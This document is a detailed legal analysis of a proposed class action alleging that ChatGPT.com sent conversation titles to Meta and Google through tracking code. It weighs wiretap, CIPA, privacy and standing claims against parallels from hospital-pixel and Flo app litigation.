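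The difference is probably in how much people say about each subject. A search engine works best with a few words, and the searcher then reads someone else's web page. A chatbot gives better answers to people who explain their situation, and it often asks for more detail. In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), Zhiping Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users and concluded that the human-like exchange encouraged more sensitive disclosures. That fits Couture's allegation that OpenAI encourages people to confide in ChatGPT. However, the study was small, and it didn't test what the same people would tell a search engine about the same problem, which would be a fairer comparison.

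A chat's title reduces a long and candid conversation to a few words, about the length of a search. If the woman in the earlier example had searched Google for "breast lump concerns", she would have revealed as much to Google as the title allegedly would have. But she would have done so knowingly, and Meta would not have received the search.

### Do they believe the conversation is private?

Research suggests that many people share Couture's expectation of privacy, and that some assume the law guarantees it. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns Toward the Use of General-Purpose LLM Chatbots for Mental Health* (Jabari Kwesi and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 21 Americans who had used chatbots for mental health support. Participants wrongly believed that the law protected these conversations as it protects sessions with a licensed therapist. They tended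 to treat the chatbot's apparent empathy as a sign that it was accountable, and they saw less need to guard their emotional disclosures than information such as financial data.

Other users know they are taking a risk. Zhang and colleagues found that people constantly weigh privacy against usefulness and convenience, although many of their participants misunderstood how the systems handle data. The phrase "fair game" in the study's title reflects the view that giving up some data is a reasonable exchange for the service. We can't infer from interviews with 19 or 21 people how common either attitude is among hundreds of millions of users. A person can also expect OpenAI to keep a conversation, or even train on it, without expecting Facebook to receive information about it.

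In *Privacy Who?*, a Futurism article about the ChatGPT and Perplexity lawsuits, Harrison Dupré notes that few places online are genuinely private and advises people to treat AI companies as ordinary tech companies. That is sensible advice, but it implies that many people don't yet see them that way.

In another proposed class action, two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats are, and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Like Couture, they benefit from saying they expected privacy, so their suit is weak evidence of what the average user believes.

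OpenAI has argued for its users' privacy when it suited the company. In a 2025 copyright dispute, a court ordered it to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* recounts how OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost. Objecting to a court order is different from promising never to share anything with a vendor, so the two positions don't strictly contradict each other. But it would be awkward for OpenAI to argue now that people have no reason to think of these conversations as private.

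## Where does it matter in law that a conversation is sensitive?

Most of the laws Couture's lawyers rely on apply whether or not a conversation is sensitive, although the lawyers stress how private ChatGPT conversations are. The Federal Wiretap Act and section 631 of CIPA protect a question about football as fully as one about cancer. Sensitivity is explicitly part of only one of her four claims, invasion of privacy. It affects the other three indirectly, because a federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a real injury. Since August 2025, federal judges in California have dismissed a series of tracking cases because the data was too ordinary to show such an injury.

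### The "contents" of a communication

The Federal Wiretap Act defines the contents of a communication as "any information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning" of it, whatever the subject.

A conversation title fits this definition well, because it summarises what the conversation is about. "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" and "Breast Lump Concerns" are equally contents. The rest of what ChatGPT.com allegedly sent probably isn't contents. In *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled that Facebook IDs and the addresses of the pages people were viewing were only records about a communication. The cookies, the hashed email and the session ID look like such records, so the claim depends almost entirely on the title.

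OpenAI could object that ChatGPT, not the user, wrote the title, but this seems weak because ChatGPT's side of the conversation is also a communication.

The subject is also irrelevant under section 631, which covers reading the "contents or meaning" of a message in transit. A claim that fails on another point therefore still fails, even if the subject is very private. In October 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled against an anonymous plaintiff who had sued Eating Recovery Center, which treats eating disorders, over the Meta Pixel on its website. Chhabria found that Meta had not "read" the data while it was in transit (Maatman, Donoho and colleagues, 2025, *California Federal Court Narrows CIPA “In-Transit” Liability for Common Website Advertising Technology*). Because CIPA is part of California's Penal Code, he applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal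 law in the defendant's favour. He also urged the state legislature to modernise the law.

That reasoning is awkward for Couture because Bursor & Fisher write that Meta receives each message from the ChatGPT site and then "immediately views" the information, which puts the viewing after the message has arrived. But Chhabria's ruling doesn't bind Judge Huff. He also ruled at summary judgment, when the judge considers the evidence both sides have gathered, whereas Huff has only the complaint to go on.

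Under the Wiretap Act, interception means the "acquisition" of contents with a device, so collecting titles could violate the law even if no person or program ever looked at them. But the Ninth Circuit held in *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002) that the acquisition must happen during transmission.

### A "confidential" communication

Section 632 of CIPA covers only confidential communications, which it defines as those whose circumstances reasonably indicate that someone taking part wants to keep them among the participants. In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), California's Supreme Court interpreted this to mean that a participant reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording. Two people discussing a recipe behind a closed door could meet that test, but a conversation about a divorce probably wouldn't if it took place on a crowded bus.

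A conversation's private subject can still be evidence of what people expected. In *Frasco v. Flo Health, Inc.* (Northern District of California, 2025), a jury found that Meta violated section 632 by recording what women entered in Flo, a period-tracking app. Three of the women testified that they considered their answers highly sensitive and wouldn't otherwise have shared them freely. In his post-trial order refusing to break up the class, Judge James Donato cited this testimony and Flo's privacy policy, which promised not to share information about users' cycles.

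OpenAI could also make two of the arguments that failed for Meta in that case. One was that the answers weren't confidential because users knew Flo was storing them. Donato replied that the exclusion applies when people expect an outsider to listen or record, and Flo was a party to the exchange. Couture could say the same of ChatGPT. Users can see that OpenAI keeps their conversations, but that doesn't mean they expect Facebook to receive the titles.

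Meta also said it had received only a "secondhand" version of what users told the app. When a woman tapped "I want to get pregnant", the app logged her choice under a label in its code, and Meta's software collected the label. Donato ruled that the label didn't have to match her exact words, and that the jury could treat it as revealing, in real time, how the app had interpreted her choice. A ChatGPT title also shows how the software interpreted what someone wrote, so this part of the order may help Couture, although the title might reach Meta later than Flo's labels did.

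OpenAI has stronger replies. According to MediaPost, it argues that its policies "expressly inform users" that their prompts may go to third parties, whereas Flo had promised not to share its users' data. It could also cite *People v. Nakai* (2010), in which a California appeals court held that a man's online chat messages weren't confidential, partly because the recipient could easily share them.

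The biggest weakness in Couture's section 632 claim may be the question of who did the recording, which has nothing to do with how private the conversations were. In this part of the complaint, Bursor & Fisher accuse Meta and Google of eavesdropping, but Couture is suing OpenAI. Section 631 expressly covers those who help, while section 632 has no such wording. In the Flo case, the class brought its section 632 claim against Meta and Google and used other laws against the company that owned the app.

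### A "highly offensive" intrusion

A claim of intrusion upon seclusion requires an intentional intrusion into someone's private affairs that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The related claim under California's constitution requires a protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy and a serious invasion. To decide either claim, a court has to consider what the data revealed.

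The *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American case law that judges often cite, gives the example of someone who invades a neighbour's privacy by photographing their bedroom through a telescope for two weeks. Sharing the chat title "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" is far less serious. Sending Meta the title "Breast Lump Concerns" with a Facebook ID is at least arguably an invasion of privacy, because it links a fear about cancer to a particular person without their knowledge.

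Other factors matter too, such as the motive and how common the practice is. In *Folgelstrom v. Lamps Plus* (2011), a California appeals court described a shop's collection of customers' addresses for marketing as "routine commercial behavior". OpenAI has described the tracking code as ordinary technology, and could use this ruling to argue that ordinary practices aren't highly offensive. But a shopper's address is much less revealing than a question about cancer, so the ruling fits Couture's football example better than her health questions.

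OpenAI could also argue that it didn't intrude on anything, since users gave it their conversations voluntarily. Passing information on looks more like disclosure than intrusion. But the traditional claim for disclosing private facts requires publicity, and sending a title to two companies probably doesn't count. Couture's lawyers chose to claim intrusion, which is the better option, though neither claim fits perfectly.

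### Standing and the pet shop

Standing requires an injury that is "concrete", meaning real rather than abstract. A defendant's breaking the law isn't enough by itself. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The bureau sent only 1,853 of those people's reports to other businesses, and the Supreme Court ruled that only those 1,853 could sue over the error. The Court told judges to compare an alleged injury with harms that American courts have traditionally recognised.

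In *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2025) applied this to website tracking. Ashley Popa had browsed a pet shop's website, which used Microsoft Clarity to record visitors' clicks, mouse movements and typing. She sued under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law and for intrusion upon seclusion. Writing for a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, Rakoff found no concrete injury and upheld the dismissal of both claims.

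Rakoff compared her experience with traditional privacy claims, which require something highly offensive. Microsoft had learned at most which pet products she liked and the name of her street. He likened this to a shop assistant watching customers to see which aisles are popular.

Popa argued that a violation of a privacy law should always be enough for standing, and earlier Ninth Circuit decisions contained language supporting her. Rakoff replied that those cases had still considered what happened to the particular plaintiffs. In one of them, Facebook had allegedly compiled people's browsing into detailed profiles after they logged out. The wiretapping law Popa sued under didn't require the data to be sensitive, but its sensitivity still mattered in deciding whether she had standing.

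Rakoff did leave room for claims like Couture's. He wrote that tracking software could be offensive in some circumstances, for example if it involved "sensitive medical or financial information", but that Popa hadn't plausibly alleged anything of the kind. Couture says she discussed her health and finances with ChatGPT, among other subjects, though Rakoff didn't rule that such data is always enough.

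The standing requirement also conflicts with CIPA, which lets a plaintiff recover money without having suffered actual damages. California can set that rule for its own courts, but it can't override the constitutional limits on federal courts. If Huff found that Couture lacked standing, Couture might be able to bring her CIPA claims again in state court. Huff must consider standing even if OpenAI doesn't raise it, because the parties can't waive it.

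### What judges have done since *Popa*

Some later cases involved data as mundane as Popa's. A judge dismissed a suit against USA Today in April 2026 because it concerned IP addresses, locations and browser types, according to Inside Class Actions' *Another Court Dismisses Website Privacy Suit for Lack of Article III Standing* (2026). Inside Privacy's *Court Applies Popa to Dismiss CIPA Pen Register Claim* describes a similar result for the news site Politico. Couture's allegations are clearly stronger than those in either case.

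*Timothee v. Meta*, a case about food banks, is more worrying for her. Tracking code on food banks' websites allegedly disclosed the plaintiffs' addresses and their intention to get help with food. Some plaintiffs also alleged that it revealed hardship or disability. *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (Inside Class Actions, 2026) reports that the judge still found no concrete injury. If that ruling is right, the title of a ChatGPT conversation about finding a food bank might not be enough for standing either, even though many people would be embarrassed if others saw it.

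The judge in *Timothee* also said the proposed nationwide class was too broad. That could be a problem for Couture, who wants to use California privacy law on behalf of people across the country. But Donato certified a nationwide class for intrusion upon seclusion in the Flo case.

In October 2026, a federal judge dismissed a proposed class action over the Meta Pixel on the California Department of Motor Vehicles website. The plaintiffs hadn't shown that Meta received any personal or embarrassing information, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit*. MLex's *Meta opposes class certification in Calif. DMV Pixel-tracking case* (2026) reports that Meta argued in February that it never received either plaintiff's disability status and that the remaining data showed only non-sensitive browsing.

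The same suit had apparently survived an earlier attempt to end it. MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Privacy Claims Over Data Collection From Motor Vehicles Site* reports that a man named Gershzon alleged Meta used the department's data to identify and categorise people for advertising, and that Judge Susan Illston allowed the case to continue. The plaintiffs seem to have got past that first stage by alleging what Meta could learn from such data, but later lost over what it had actually learned about them.

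Couture could face the same problem. A plaintiff needs only plausible allegations to survive a motion to dismiss, but must prove standing when seeking class certification. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cites a ruling on this in the litigation over tax-filing websites. To seek class certification, Couture would need evidence that her own browser sent a revealing title, not just an account of how the Pixel works.

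The suit over Google's Gemini assistant failed earlier because it lacked specifics. Thomas Thele and another user accused Google of turning Gemini on by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. They listed the medical, financial and other information it could draw from people's messages, but Thele didn't identify which messages were involved, according to the National Law Review. Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026 because the plaintiffs hadn't shown harm, Reuters reported in *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). She allowed them to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*.

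Vivian Wen, a lawyer who writes for Inside Class Actions, quotes Wise's main objection, which was that the plaintiffs hadn't specified any of their personal data that Gemini had "actually accessed or used" and had alleged only what Gemini could have done.

Couture alleges more than that, since her lawyers recorded ChatGPT.com sending a title to Meta and Google. But that title was about the Super Bowl, and in the May complaint she describes her own questions only by category, much as Thele did. She could probably fix this by naming a single title, such as one about a diagnosis or a debt, and alleging that the tracking code sent it while she was logged in to Facebook.

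The Gemini ruling could also weaken Couture's request for a court order to stop the tracking. Wise held that the plaintiffs faced no real and immediate threat, partly because they could switch the feature off. Because the Stony Brook researchers found that OpenAI had removed the trackers that collected titles, Couture may struggle to show a continuing threat. She could still claim damages for past tracking.

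Courts have reached different results in these cases. In May 2026, a judge let claims proceed alleging that Meta used the Pixel and weaknesses in Android to identify people who were browsing anonymously, according to *California Federal Judge Trims Class Action Complaint Against Meta And Google* (Mealey's, 2026). Two months before *Popa*, a different Ninth Circuit panel revived a suit against the department store Bloomingdale's over similar recording technology, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Prevails In Privacy Battle Over 'Session Replay'*. Inside Class Actions describes a trend towards dismissal, but its contributors include lawyers who defend companies in these cases.

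### One plaintiff's injury and a class of millions

Even if Couture has standing, millions of others in the proposed class might not. It includes people who asked ChatGPT only about football and recipes, and their position would resemble Popa's. In *Lewis v. Magnite*, on 20 July 2026, a judge refused to certify a class because the court would have had to check each person's injury separately. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls the case significant for companies defending such suits and one of the first to apply *Popa* at class certification.

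The Flo case avoided this difficulty because every new user had to complete the same survey about her periods, and the class included only people who had entered information about menstruation or pregnancy. Donato concluded that common evidence could settle whether the data was private, although he certified that class three months before *Popa*. ChatGPT users write about anything they like. Couture's lawyers could propose a narrower class, such as people whose titles contained medical terms, but someone would then have to search millions of titles to find its members, whose complaint is that outsiders saw their titles.

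### How the crime-tort exception works

The federal claim has another obstacle, which depends on why OpenAI installed the code. The argument goes through four steps.

1. OpenAI is a party to every ChatGPT conversation, so the Wiretap Act ordinarily allows it to intercept them or let someone else do so. Unlike CIPA, federal law needs only one party's consent.
2. That protection disappears if the purpose of the interception was to commit a crime or a tort, which is a civil wrong such as intrusion upon seclusion.
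3. The crime or tort must be something beyond the interception. In *Sussman v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999), a case about a reporter who secretly filmed people at a telephone psychic service, the Ninth Circuit focused on what the person making the recording intended to do with it.
4. The plaintiff therefore needs an unlawful later use, and must connect it to the purpose of the interception.

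In a hospital case, HIPAA can provide the separate offence because it makes it a crime to knowingly disclose identifiable patient information without authorisation. If a hospital's website collects a patient's search for a cancer specialist and passes it to Meta, plaintiffs can argue that the disclosure is a separate offence from the interception. The hospital can still reply that it only wanted to improve its marketing, and courts have disagreed about this defence.

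A tax preparer who knowingly or recklessly discloses information that a customer provided for a tax return commits a misdemeanour under 26 U.S.C. 7216 and can be imprisoned for up to a year.

Couture's lawyers, Bursor & Fisher, cite neither law against OpenAI. HIPAA covers health care providers, insurers and their contractors, and doesn't apply to a chatbot just because someone asks it about an illness. The lawyers instead rely on CIPA and invasion of privacy, "among others". This argument risks being circular, because if the alleged crime is wiretapping under CIPA, the interception and the crime look like the same act, and almost every state wiretapping claim would allow a federal one.

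*Brown v. Google* (2021) concerned data that Google collected from people using private browsing. The judge held that linking this data to users' existing profiles was a further use, which could itself violate CIPA and amount to a privacy tort. Couture similarly alleges that Meta and Google added the titles to what they already knew about people.

But in *Brown*, Google both collected the data and built the profiles. In Couture's case, Meta and Google allegedly did the linking, while the protection at stake is OpenAI's. She would have to persuade Huff that OpenAI installed the code so that Meta and Google would do this, or at least that OpenAI's own use of the data for advertising was wrongful. The lawyers cite two other favourable rulings, *Marden v. LMND Medical Group* and *R.C. v. Walgreen*, both from 2024. The defendants in those cases were a medical group and a pharmacy chain, so their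 role was closer to OpenAI's, but the setting was medical.

Other judges have been less receptive. In *In re DoubleClick* (2001), an early case about advertising cookies, a New York judge found that the company's purpose was to make money, not to commit torts against internet users. More recently, a California court ruled that the party exception barred a federal wiretapping claim over tracking on a hotel website. The plaintiff added claims for intrusion and violation of section 632, but the court dismissed the amended complaint for lack of standing, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Court Dismisses Amended Complaint in Hotel Website Wiretapping Suit* (2026).

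Sensitivity can help here, depending on which wrong Couture relies on. For intrusion upon seclusion, the later use must be highly offensive, so a title about a breast lump would help her much more than one about football. Under CIPA, the subject doesn't matter, but the circularity problem is harder to avoid.

Failure on this point would end the federal claim but not the CIPA claims, since California requires everyone's consent. The case would then be much smaller, because the only nationwide claim left would be invasion of privacy.

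### What the damages could add up to

The $5 billion figure for a million Californians under CIPA assumes one violation per person, at $5,000 each. If each person had ten titles and a court counted every title as a separate violation, the total would be $50 billion.

The Wiretap Act allows each person to claim $10,000, or $100 a day if they were affected on more than 100 days. Someone affected on 150 days could claim $15,000. At $10,000 each, one million people could claim $10 billion. Couture's lawyers estimate that her nationwide class includes millions of people, so the theoretical total is higher.

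Federal judges may reduce the federal award. The Act allows "such relief as may be appropriate", and courts have considered, among other factors, how severe the violation was and how far it intruded on the plaintiff's privacy. The subject of a conversation can therefore affect the damages for a federal claim even though it does not affect whether someone broke the law.

Meta argued that judges should have the same discretion over damages under CIPA. The Northern District of California disagreed, because the California legislature had set the amount at $5,000 and given judges no discretion to change it. Under that reading, a football fan and a cancer patient would get the same sum. Other judges don't have to follow the ruling.

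The US Constitution may limit total damages. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a company faced $925 million in damages, at $500 for each of about 1.85 million automated phone calls. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the trial judge to consider whether the total was so disproportionate that it violated due process. Donato didn't decide that question in the Flo case because Meta had devoted only one sentence to it.

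The Flo case also shows that defendants can settle for far less than the theoretical total. The class could include about 1.6 million people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025), which would mean $8 billion at $5,000 each. The settlements with the other companies come to $59.5 million, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page from Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the firms representing the users. That figure is probably a better indication than $5 billion of what OpenAI would pay to end Couture's case early, though it isn't a guide to what Meta will owe, because the other companies avoided a verdict by settling.

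### Sensitivity, claim by claim

| Claim or requirement | Main test | Sensitivity | Effect on a conversation title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | Interception of "contents" | Irrelevant | A football title counts as much as a medical one |
| Crime-tort exception | Purpose of committing a separate crime or tort | Helpful, and required if the tort is intrusion | A medical title makes the later use look more offensive |
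| CIPA section 631 | Reading contents in transit without everyone's consent | Irrelevant | Timing matters more than the subject |
| CIPA section 632 | Recording a "confidential" communication | Helpful | A private subject supports an expectation of confidentiality |
| Invasion of privacy | A serious or highly offensive intrusion | Required in practice | A football title would almost certainly fail |
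| Standing, for every claim | A concrete injury to the plaintiff | Usually required since *Popa* | Couture probably needs a revealing title of her own |
| Federal damages | An appropriate award, at the judge's discretion | Helpful | A medical title supports a full award |
| CIPA damages | $5,000 per violation, or three times actual damages if greater | Irrelevant to the fixed sum | Every title has the same value |

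## How did the argument fare against hospitals?

Since 2022, patients have accused Meta and many hospitals of much the same conduct that Couture alleges, and judges have let several of the main cases go ahead. Parts of her May complaint seem to come from such lawsuits, including its stray references to patients and to California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (CMIA). That law restricts what health care providers may disclose. Bursor & Fisher also write that ChatGPT users have an interest in preventing the spread of their "protected health information", HIPAA's term for identifiable patient data. They say twice that Couture never gave "express written authorization", which HIPAA generally requires before a hospital may share a patient's data for marketing.

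Most of this is untidy but harmless, though one phrase is part of the argument. In the section 632 claim, the lawyers say users expected confidentiality partly because of "the protected nature of the information at issue". A hospital patient can name the laws that protect such information, but Couture would struggle to do so because OpenAI isn't her health care provider. It is unclear from published accounts of the amended complaint whether her lawyers have removed these passages.

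### What hospital websites sent

The Markup, a nonprofit news organisation, started the wave of hospital lawsuits with an investigation published on 16 June 2022. Its reporters found the Meta Pixel on the websites of 33 of Newsweek's top 100 US hospitals, where it sent data to Meta when someone clicked a button to book an appointment. On one Cleveland hospital's site, the pixel sent the text of the button, the doctor's name and the search term the reporters used to find her, "pregnancy termination". The reporters also found the pixel inside the password-protected patient portals of seven health systems.

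An anonymous patient sued Meta the next day, in a case now called *In re Meta Pixel Healthcare Litigation*. Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described the allegations in his *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2022). When patients of the MedStar health system clicked "Log in" to enter their portal, the pixel allegedly sent Meta the button's text, details of the current page and the next one, and cookies that identified the patients. Meta replied that its code was not on the login page itself, but acknowledged that it was on a page with a button leading there.

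The patients' lawyers later obtained Meta's own records. In Cohen Milstein's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification* (2025), they list what Meta had received from MedStar's site about one person:

- a click on "Log In" at the patient portal
- a click on "Request an Appointment" from an article about heart palpitations
- a visit to a named doctor's page
- a search for "diabetes"
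- visits to pages about diabetes and ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease

None of these items is longer than a ChatGPT conversation title, so the hospital cases have progressed far using fragments about as short as the ones Couture describes.

The patients also had some evidence that ads followed visits to hospital websites. Their expert, Richard Smith, looked up ulcerative colitis on a hospital website and saw a Facebook ad about it within two hours. One such ad could be a coincidence, but Smith reported more than a dozen health-related ads after visiting five hospital sites. Couture's original complaint doesn't mention any ad that followed a conversation with ChatGPT.

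### Public pages and patient portals

Hospitals have done best in disputes over pages that anyone can read. In December 2022, the US Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces HIPAA, warned that the law could apply to tracking code on hospitals' public pages as well as in their portals. In the department's view, a hospital could violate HIPAA by telling a tracking company a visitor's IP address and that they had viewed a page about a particular condition. The department revised this guidance in March 2024 so that HIPAA's coverage depended on the reason for the visit. The law wouldn't cover data from the visit if a student was reading about a hospital's cancer services for a term paper, but it would if someone was seeking a second opinion on their brain tumour.

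The American Hospital Association had already sued over the guidance in Texas. On 20 June 2024, Judge Mark Pittman struck down the part about public pages. He reasoned that a hospital cannot tell the student from the patient, so an IP address and a page visit don't reveal anyone's health. The department appealed but dropped the appeal that August. The guidance on patient portals remained in place.

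The Ninth Circuit had taken a similar view in *Smith v. Facebook* (2018), a case about people who had read about cancer and other illnesses on health organisations' websites. The court ruled for Facebook, partly because public information about a disease can't by itself reveal a reader's medical history. Orrick distinguished that case in 2022 because a click to enter a portal suggests that someone is a patient of a particular hospital.

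Massachusetts' highest court made a similar distinction in *Vita v. New England Baptist Hospital* (2024). Kathleen Vita had looked up doctors and medical conditions on two hospitals' public websites. The court found that the state's wiretapping law clearly protected conversations and messages between people, but did not clearly cover browsing a website. Because the law carries criminal penalties, the court resolved that ambiguity in the hospitals' favor. It also noted that Vita had not accused the hospitals of sharing patient records or messages to doctors.

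However, people who used public pages can sometimes still pursue a claim. In January 2024, Orrick rejected Meta's argument that patients couldn't sue for invasion of privacy because they might have used public pages, according to *In re Meta Pixel Healthcare Litigation*, a summary by Cohen Milstein, one of the patients' law firms. He was deciding only whether the claims could continue.

### The patients' case against Meta

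Orrick had been cautious at first. On 22 December 2022, he refused to order Meta to stop collecting patients' data while the case continued. He called the allegations "troubling" and thought the patients might have strong claims, but they could get such an order only if the law and facts were clearly on their side.

Meta argued that it didn't want the data. Its terms forbid website owners from sending it health or financial information, and it uses a filter meant to detect such data and keep it out of its advertising systems. Orrick wrote that he couldn't yet tell "where the truth lies".

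Meta then tried to have the case dismissed. At a hearing, its lawyer argued that no legal doctrine made the company liable when outsiders chose to send it data it had banned. The patients' lawyer, Jay Barnes, replied that he had given Meta a list of the medical websites still sending such data, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances swath of medical privacy class action against Meta* recounts. The patients counted at least 664 hospital systems or other medical web properties that had sent it. In September 2023, Orrick let them pursue claims under federal wiretapping law, a California privacy law and Meta's promises to its users, according to Reuters' *Meta Platforms must face medical privacy class action* (2023).

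The dispute then turned to whether millions of patients could sue together. Their lawyer Andre Mura argued in June 2026 that every patient could reasonably expect a provider not to share health information linked to their identity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Calls Class Treatment in Health Data Pixel Suit Improper* (2026). Orrick asked how anyone could reliably value something that has no market, according to Daily Journal's *Meta class bid turns on value of health data* (2026).

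He certified four classes on 30 October. Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit* reports that he rejected Meta's attacks on the idea that the patients' common questions outweighed their individual ones. The classes cover Facebook users from June 2018 onwards, and Richards (2026), in *Judge certifies four classes in Meta Pixel health data class action*, describes them as follows:

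- **Patient status.** Users whose clicks on portal, appointment, bill payment or diagnostic buttons reached Meta.
- **Health information.** Users whose communications identifying a doctor, condition or treatment reached Meta.
- **Prescription drugs.** Users who communicated with a prescription drug's website and had a prescription for that drug.
- **Device intrusion.** Users whose devices received a Meta cookie or ran Meta's code while on a provider's site.

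All four classes can sue for intrusion upon seclusion, breach of contract and unauthorised access to their computers. The first three can also sue for wiretapping. The order is a major success for the patients, but it doesn't establish that Meta broke the law. IBTimes UK's *Meta Accused of Tracking Patients' Medical Appointments, Prescriptions, and Health Conditions* (2026) reports that Meta still blames the providers, saying they control how they install and configure the pixel.

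OpenAI can't make that defence, because it owns the website and is accused of installing the code. But the patients can rely on Meta's promise that its partners had the right to share their data, whereas Couture hasn't sued for breach of contract.

Richards reports that Orrick's order limited part of the CIPA claim to people who were communicating from California or with a provider based there. Couture proposed her CIPA claims only for Californians who used ChatGPT in the state. Since OpenAI is based in San Francisco, her lawyers could perhaps have tried to include users outside California.

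Meta's filter could complicate Couture's case as well. If it worked on ChatGPT titles, it might have kept "Breast Lump Concerns" out of Meta's advertising systems but let "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" through. The most private titles would then be the least likely to have affected the ads people saw. But the filter acts on data after Meta has received it, so it wouldn't undermine the claim that OpenAI disclosed the title.

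### Suits against the providers themselves

Couture's position is closer to that of patients who sued the website's owner. In *Doe v. Adventist Health System/West*, patients accused a hospital group of letting Meta and Google collect data from its websites. A trial judge refused to let them sue as a class, but the California Court of Appeal largely reversed that ruling on 24 July 2026. The opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *Doe v. Adventist Health System/West* (2026), deals separately with a public questionnaire and a patient portal.

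The questionnaire estimated people's risk of a disease. Adventist advertised it on Facebook and used the tracking code to learn which ads worked. The patients offered evidence that whenever someone submitted the questionnaire, the code sent Meta and Google a link to the completed report. The court had no doubt that these reports contained medical information. It ruled that the patients could pursue their wiretapping and CMIA claims over the questionnaire as a class.

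The portal had only Google Analytics, and Adventist's contractor had tried to limit the data it sent. Software replaced patient numbers with generic labels and removed search terms from page addresses. The court still allowed a class for the CIPA wiretapping claim, because the code sent the same basic data whenever a patient logged in. It refused one under the CMIA. Horvitz & Levy's *Class certification warranted for hospital's alleged use of tracking-pixel software* (2026) explains that the remaining descriptions in the page addresses varied from patient to patient, so someone would have had to check whether each person's data included medical information.

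ChatGPT titles have features of both. If the code sent a title from every conversation, a court could decide for everyone at once whether titles are the contents of a communication. But titles vary far more than a portal's page addresses, so it would be much harder to decide that way whether the titles were private.

The Court of Appeal also adopted the federal definition of "contents" for CIPA, which should help Couture because titles fit that definition well. The court left open whether Meta and Google "viewed" medical information if only their algorithms processed it. Huff would probably give weight to the court's reading of California law, but federal rules determine whether she can certify a class. Because *Adventist* was in state court, the patients also didn't have to satisfy the federal standing rules the court applied in *Popa*.

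Jonathan Lynch alleged that Express Scripts, an online pharmacy, let Meta collect his health information through the pixel. On 17 June 2026, at the same stage that Couture's case has reached, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín refused to dismiss his CIPA claim. She accepted his allegation that Meta intercepted his communications in transit, because Meta learned about his sign-in to the customer portal before Express Scripts did, according to Bloomberg Law's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026).

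This result is more favourable than the one in the eating disorder case, where Judge Chhabria found that Meta hadn't read the data in transit. But Couture can't easily copy Lynch's argument about timing. ChatGPT has to receive a prompt before it can write a title, so OpenAI would have had the user's message before Meta received anything about it.

Express Scripts won part of its motion against the federal wiretapping claim. It also argued that Lynch had consented, but this didn't defeat either claim for health information (Mealey's, *Judge Partly Denies Online Pharmacy's Motion To Dismiss Wiretap, CIPA Claims*, 2026). The sensitivity of the data seems to have made a difference here, and OpenAI also relies heavily on consent.

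### The Flo verdict

The period-tracking app Flo is probably the closest parallel to ChatGPT, because its owner was a technology company that people trusted with intimate information. The women who sued couldn't rely on a hospital's duty to its patients, but they still won against Meta.

The plaintiffs tried to use California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (CMIA) against Flo. During the trial in July 2025, Judge Donato told their lawyers that they appeared to have "an insurmountable problem" with the CMIA claim. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025), the evidence didn't fit the law's definitions of a patient, a provider of health care or medical information. Donato invited the plaintiffs to file a short brief, but they settled with Flo instead. A similar claim against OpenAI would probably face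 the same problem, which may be why Couture's lawyers cite the law without suing under it.

The trial also showed how little of what a user enters has to reach Meta. Meta's software received a woman's goal, such as getting pregnant, almost in full from Flo's compulsory survey. But when the survey asked when her last period had started, the software received only "known" or "unknown", depending on whether she gave a date.

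Meta also received Flo's own calculations, for example that a woman was past the fertile days of her cycle. The women's expert, Serge Egelman, compared them to the second half of a conversation. This is another parallel with ChatGPT's titles, which the software also generates.

The jury unanimously found on 1 August 2025 that Meta had violated section 632, after two weeks of evidence and about three hours of deliberation. It did not consider section 631, because Donato had refused to certify a class for that claim. He upheld the verdict in September.

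Google had agreed to pay $48 million, Flo $8 million and Flurry, an analytics company, $3.5 million. The Northern District of California was due to hold a hearing on these settlements on 29 October 2026, and women who wanted a share had until 15 October to claim.

### Settlements and failed classes

Several hospital groups have also settled. Each average below is the settlement before lawyers' fees, divided by the number of people the group had notified about its tracking code.

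| Hospital group | Settlement | People notified | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente | Up to $47.5 million | 13.4 million | About $3.50 |
| Advocate Aurora Health | $12.2 million | 3 million | About $4 |
| Novant Health | $6.6 million | 1.36 million | About $5 |

Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, had agreed to pay $18.4 million in a similar case before The Markup's investigation. Per class member, all these settlements are tiny compared with the $5,000 per violation that CIPA allows. At $4 a person, OpenAI could settle with a class of five million for $20 million. The averages don't show what each claimant received, since many people never submit a claim and the rest share the money.

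In March 2026, a California judge tentatively refused preliminary approval of a settlement between Cottage Health and patients who had sued it under CIPA and the CMIA (Santa Barbara Superior Court, *Tentative Ruling*, 2026).

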